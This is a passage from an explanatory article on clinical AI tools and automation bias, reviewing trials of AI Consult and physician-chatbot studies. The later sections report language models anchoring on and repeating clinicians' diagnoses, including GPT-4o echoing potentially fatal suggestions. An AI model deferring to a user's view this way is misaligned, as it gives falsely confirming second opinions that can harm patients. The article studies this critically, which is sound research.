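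Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more of them. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread over the clinics. But the evidence for a benefit is weak, since it appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance.

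The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The control group may also have performed unusually well. If many of the same clinicians took part in both studies, some in the control group had just spent up to 11 weeks using AI Consult and may have kept habits they learned from it. Those habits would be a benefit of the tool, but they would make it look less useful in the trial.

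The quality of the notes improved again. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often in the AI group, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

- The advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%.
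- Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.
- The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Since nearly all the advice was good and clinicians seldom followed all of it, most of the unjustified choices must have been under-reliance. Unlike in the earlier rollout, nobody offered clinicians incentives to act on the alerts. The trial's results therefore better reflect what happens when a clinic just switches the tool on, but they are less useful for judging what the tool could achieve with coaching.

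### What an interruption costs

Sepsis Watch and AI Consult both interrupt clinicians, and both teams had learned from earlier warnings that staff ignored. An interruption helps only if the warning is right and the clinician has not already thought of it. On average,

$$\text{interruptions per useful warning} = \frac{1}{\text{share that are right} \times \text{share of those that are new}}$$

At Duke, 20% of the high-risk warnings were right. If half of those were new to the physician, physicians would take ten calls for each useful one. About 92% of the advice in AI Consult's red alerts was appropriate, so if half of that was new, clinicians would be interrupted about twice for each useful warning. The figure of one half is invented, but Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that the tool's recommendations helped about half the time and were seldom wrong. A clinician can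 also deal with a pop-up about the notes on the screen in seconds, while a phone call may interrupt a physician who is resuscitating another patient.

Raising the threshold for an interruption reduces this burden but makes it easier for clinicians to overlook useful advice. Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged the boy's raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was yellow, so a busier clinician could have left it unopened.

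A tool that never interrupts has the opposite weakness, because people may take in its output without examining it, like the radiologist at Urbanside who began to give bone ages to the month. The heart-pump slide was meant to prevent this by making disagreements easy to see. How well that works depends on whether the model and the doctors make different mistakes.

In an invented example, a team makes the wrong decision for 10 patients in 100 and the model is wrong for 20. If their errors are unrelated, the model's predictions contradict eight of the team's ten wrong decisions. But the team and the model rely on the same medical record, so they may make the same mistakes. If they share five, the model contradicts only the other five. For the five patients they both get wrong, the slide shows a prediction that supports the wrong decision, and the team moves on more confidently than it would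 have without the model.

The timing of advice matters as well as its prominence. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that advice may be superfluous if it appears after the doctor has entered an order, which fits what Penda learned about checking notes on the way to the pharmacy. But a tool that gives advice earlier has less information to work with, and clinicians may anchor on the advice if they see it before forming their own view. AI Consult partly avoids this anchoring by responding only to what the clinician has already written.

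### Supporting reasoning instead of giving answers

All these designs change how a machine's conclusion reaches the clinician, but Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object to making the conclusion the main product. They call "decision support" a misnomer for most medical AI because the software presents a ready-made answer that competes with the doctor's judgement. They argue that this limits independent reasoning and encourages automation bias, and that adding explanations or human approval does little to help.

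Sokol and colleagues criticize the way developers choose tasks. Developers find it convenient to train a model to reproduce a recorded decision and then compare its score with that of experts. But clinicians mostly manage an illness as it unfolds, and a single prediction is poorly suited to that work. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients who have identical measurements at one moment, though one is getting worse and the other is recovering. A model given only those measurements will make the same prediction for both, although the first will soon need intensive care and the second is ready to go home. They would prefer tools that follow changes over time and help doctors reason under uncertainty, for instance about when to start antibiotics.

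The main example is sepsis in children, where the definition is unsettled. The current criteria require a suspected infection, which in practice often means a doctor has ordered a test for one. A model trained on records labeled this way will partly learn when doctors suspect infection. The Duke physician who got a call after every blood culture seems to have run into the same problem in adults.

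This is an argument, not an experiment, and some of the evidence points the other way. Sokol and colleagues attribute most diagnostic errors to faulty judgement under pressure rather than lack of knowledge, but Sánchez gives gaps in knowledge about as much weight as biases. A clinician who doesn't know the current guideline may need a direct answer. Njeri values AI Consult partly because it reminds clinicians of protocols and new guidelines in clinics where they may see five or six patients an hour and often have no specialist to ask.

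The line between an answer and support for reasoning is also less sharp than Sokol and colleagues suggest. AI Consult pointed to a measurement and proposed an examination rather than diagnosing the boy's heart defect, and Njeri then had evidence that did not depend on the model. An alert that named the defect would have contained more information, but it would have been easier to accept or dismiss without using a stethoscope.

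## Physicians who consult a chatbot

Most of the tools described so far give a clinician a mark, a score or a short warning. A chatbot built on a large language model (software trained to produce text) can give a full diagnostic assessment: a ranked list of diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the tests to order next. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, report that 66% of American physicians use large language models, and that they routinely ask these models for second opinions.

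### A diagnosis that comes with reasons

A chatbot offers a diagnosis and an argument for it, whereas a radiologist who sees a mark on a mammogram still has to decide what the marked area is. Suppose a physician sees a breathless man and thinks of heart failure. The chatbot suggests pneumonia and cites the man's fever, his cough and a shadow on his X-ray. The physician finds all three in the record, but the answer omits his swollen legs, which suggest heart failure. The physician set out to explain all the findings and is now asking only whether there is good evidence for pneumonia. A chatbot could therefore replace the physician's framing of the case even if the physician checks every fact in its answer.

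This account is plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of it. Sánchez considers the related worry that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, and notes that no study in the review tested this directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis either in polished prose or as a bare label. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compares written explanations with visual ones in clinical decision support, but the two kinds differ in content as well as fluency.

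In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to work without a language model or with its output in one of several formats, and collected 2,020 assessments. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, step-by-step reasoning helped most, while short answers and bare lists could lead to misplaced confidence. According to a trade report, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

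A longer explanation may help people who can check it and mislead those who can't, so it is not necessarily more dangerous. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, an article on a vendor's website, describes a South Korean study in which a language model sometimes gave a well-written explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists who specialised in that type of scan resisted these explanations, while the others accepted them.

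### Access without much benefit

The first well-known trial of physicians with a chatbot found that they relied on it too little, if anything. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

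Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it had a median score of 92% on its own.

The physicians may have rejected good advice, but they may also have received worse advice than GPT-4 could give. Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for its solo attempts, while the physicians wrote their own questions. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4 because it rewarded thoroughness: 15 of the 19 points were for the list of diagnoses and the evidence, and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers ran GPT-4 through the cases only three times, and its advantage over physicians working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

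### What training can and can't explain

If poor questions were the problem, teaching physicians to use a chatbot should help. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran a similar trial in Pakistan, but first gave every physician 20 hours of training in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 who finished, those with a chatbot scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2).

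The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher still. But in 31% of cases the physicians did better than the chatbot, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the AI seemed to have missed.

LUMS concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential. The trial shows that trained physicians benefit from access to a chatbot, but it does not test the training itself, because both groups had it. Comparing the result with Goh's does not isolate the effect of training either. The American physicians in Goh's trial scored 74% without a chatbot, so they had much less room to improve, and those given a chatbot used an older model. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to give all the physicians the chatbot and train a random half of them.

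Medical schools are starting to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked with a chatbot in a custom web application. The paper notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training.

### Planted errors for trained physicians

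Qazi's group then tested what happens when the chatbot is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

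| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the average score on the three altered cases was about

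$$2 \times 73.3\% - 84.9\% = 61.7\%$$

The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%, so the physicians probably still made the right diagnosis in about six in ten cases when the advice was wrong, compared with nine in ten when it was right. Some resisted the wrong advice, and others presumably never looked at it.

Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much harm the errors did. Good advice could account for much of the gap between the groups, since physicians without a chatbot scored only 42.6% in the same team's earlier trial. But that trial tested different physicians, and its cases may have been harder.

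The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison. It shows that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by bad advice, but they might have done worse without the training.

### A traffic light for the chatbot's answers

A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether two cues would help physicians notice wrong advice. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also received the cues. The first stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The second gave an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

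Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of that size would be worthwhile, but the interval also includes trivial gains. Physicians received the two cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have helped than the benchmark figure, because half of the recommendations contained errors and a figure well above 50% would have made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was in this trial.

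The abstract gives one effect for all six cases, with no separate figures for correct and erroneous advice. This matters because very different effects could produce the same average:

| | Effect with correct advice | Effect with erroneous advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light helps only with errors | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Light also casts doubt on good advice | −4.8 | +20.0 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

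The numbers in both rows are invented, except for the 7.6. In the second row, the light helps in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, but does harm in a clinic where most of it is right. A hospital would need to know the light's separate effects when advice is right and when it is wrong before deciding whether to install one.

### When the light is wrong

The light probably worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the cause may be misleading details in the case, which could also mislead the other models and turn the light green for a wrong diagnosis.

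Using models from different developers should reduce this risk. When Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's medical advice, teams that combined models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. This suggests that the companies' models make partly different mistakes. But models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study in which six models disagreed significantly about how to manage the patients in four hospital scenarios. Many such decisions have no single right answer, so a light based on agreement could warn physicians about reasonable advice.

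A study of citations gives some idea of what might happen when a signal wrongly marks a chatbot's answer as reliable. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how often physicians switched to the assistant's answer when only one of the two was right.

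| | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Overall, the physicians switched in 64% of the cases where they should have and 35% of those where they should not have. They were more discerning than the endoscopists in Roser's study, who switched about equally often whether the AI system was right or wrong. But they largely stopped resisting wrong advice when a source seemed to support it.

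The citations may not have caused all of this. Physicians judged the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to think the sources support it. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but that is hard to do. Researchers could test the citations' effect properly by randomly varying which sources the physicians see.

Suppose, though, that a green light has the same effect as a supportive source, and a red one the same effect as its absence. Take 100 cases in which the physician is right and the chatbot is wrong. If the light turns red for 90 of them, the number of physicians who abandon a right answer is

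$$90 \times 0.08 + 10 \times 0.65 \approx 14$$

If the chatbot's errors are the kind that other models share, and the light turns red for only 50, the number is

$$50 \times 0.08 + 50 \times 0.65 \approx 37$$

The light's value therefore depends heavily on how well it detects real errors, and an experiment with planted errors can't measure that. A better test would use cases that ChatGPT really got wrong, as Taib's group did with cancers that a commercial system had missed.

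### Two opinions and a synthesis

Another approach is to have the physician and the chatbot each commit to an opinion and then compare them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, then write a synthesis showing where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticising each proposed diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it before submitting a final answer.

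Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. They had an hour for up to six cases, the same ones Goh's group had used. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the chatbot's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and finally revised or kept those answers.

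Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first group, 82% in the AI-second group, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The chatbot alone scored about 87% to 90%, depending on the measure, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, because there was no separate group without AI. Some of that group's seven-point improvement could therefore have come from looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's results, because they saw each case only once, but they were different physicians from the ones who scored 75%.

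Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's results to the collaborative design. This is possible, but they did not test an ordinary chatbot alongside theirs, and their physicians had more experience with generative AI than Goh's. Goh's confidence interval also reached 8 points, so the earlier trial does not rule out a gain as large as that of Everett's AI-second group.

### Which order is better

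The three-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. This result seems to contradict the usual advice that clinicians should form their own opinion first.

However, the chatbot outscored the physicians on these cases, so any arrangement that moved their answers closer to the chatbot's would raise their scores. A physician who copied its answers without thinking would have got nearly 90%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the chatbot is wrong. In the Milan mammography experiment, which included wrong advice, reading the mammogram first offered little protection.

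The AI-second group's before-and-after answers give some idea of the harm. Their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. Physicians also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes. One pointed out that a case did not mention the fever the chatbot had described. The patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, just below the usual threshold for a fever.

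### When the chatbot follows the physician

The AI-second arrangement had an unexpected weakness. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its analyses from each group with the initial diagnoses of physicians in the AI-second group. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases, where it had not received the physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

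The sample is small and covers only two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Although the physician had avoided anchoring on the chatbot, the chatbot's answer was anchored on the physician's.

This makes agreement much less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physician's diagnosis has an even chance of being right. An independent chatbot includes the diagnosis in its own list 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. If the chatbot lists it, the chance that it is right rises to

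$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2} = 80\%$$

Now suppose the chatbot simply repeats the physician's diagnosis half of the time and answers independently otherwise. It will list a right diagnosis 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, so agreement raises the chance only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%$$

A physician who doesn't know about the repetition will still treat the agreement as worth 80%. Agarwal's group found the same double counting in radiologists, but here the conversation creates the overlap. In Everett's trial, 97% of the AI-second group said the chatbot's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

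In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. They gave each model the case alone, then with an expert's opinion, and then with the opinion of an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. They told the models to do their own analysis each time.

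When the models were given the expert's opinion, their lists included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from repeating the expert's list, which contained the right answer. When they were given the misguided opinion, their lists included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. This effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's was practically unaffected. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

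Everett's trial used GPT-4o, according to Lopez and colleagues, and a less suggestible model might have given more independent second opinions. Penda's AI Consult also used GPT-4o, and it read notes that already contained the clinician's diagnosis, so its green ticks may sometimes have reflected the clinician's mistake.

Instructions can help too. In the three newer models that Lopez's group tested this way, adding that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misguided opinions. A simpler remedy would be to run the chatbot before the physician enters an opinion and hide its answer until the physician has done so, so that neither conclusion could influence the other.

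Even this would not make the chatbot fully independent in a clinic, where the physician decides what to ask, examine and type. A physician who never thinks of a torn aorta may not ask whether the pain spread to the back, and the chatbot will then receive a description that already fits the physician's theory. In these trials, the researchers wrote the cases and included the relevant findings, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases did not test this part of diagnosis.

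### Good advice that physicians leave out

Later trials have mostly found that chatbots help physicians more than Goh's first trial suggested. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 physicians. The average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which would move a physician from the middle of an unaided group to about the 58th percentile.

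Goh's group also ran a trial of 92 physicians making treatment and testing decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials that included a model working alone and also found that adding a clinician did not consistently improve on the model's performance.

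To study how physicians use AI advice, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalists cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six patients: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't, but they scored lower than plans by leading models working alone.

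In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the originals and GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the plans and the advice each contained useful items that the other lacked. The physicians made little effort to get more from the model, exchanging an average of 1.8 messages per case.

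Some of these omissions may not have been under-reliance. The scoring program often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, and busy doctors do not write down every routine follow-up. The result also applies better to management than to diagnosis, because a physician can add a blood test to a plan without removing anything but has to choose between two leading diagnoses.

Even a physician who accepts everything the model recommends is still needed to add what it leaves out. Wu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and that most of these errors were omissions. A physician who only reviews the model's list can strike out a bad recommendation but may never think of a missing one. Physicians who write a plan before opening the chatbot have a better chance of catching the omission.
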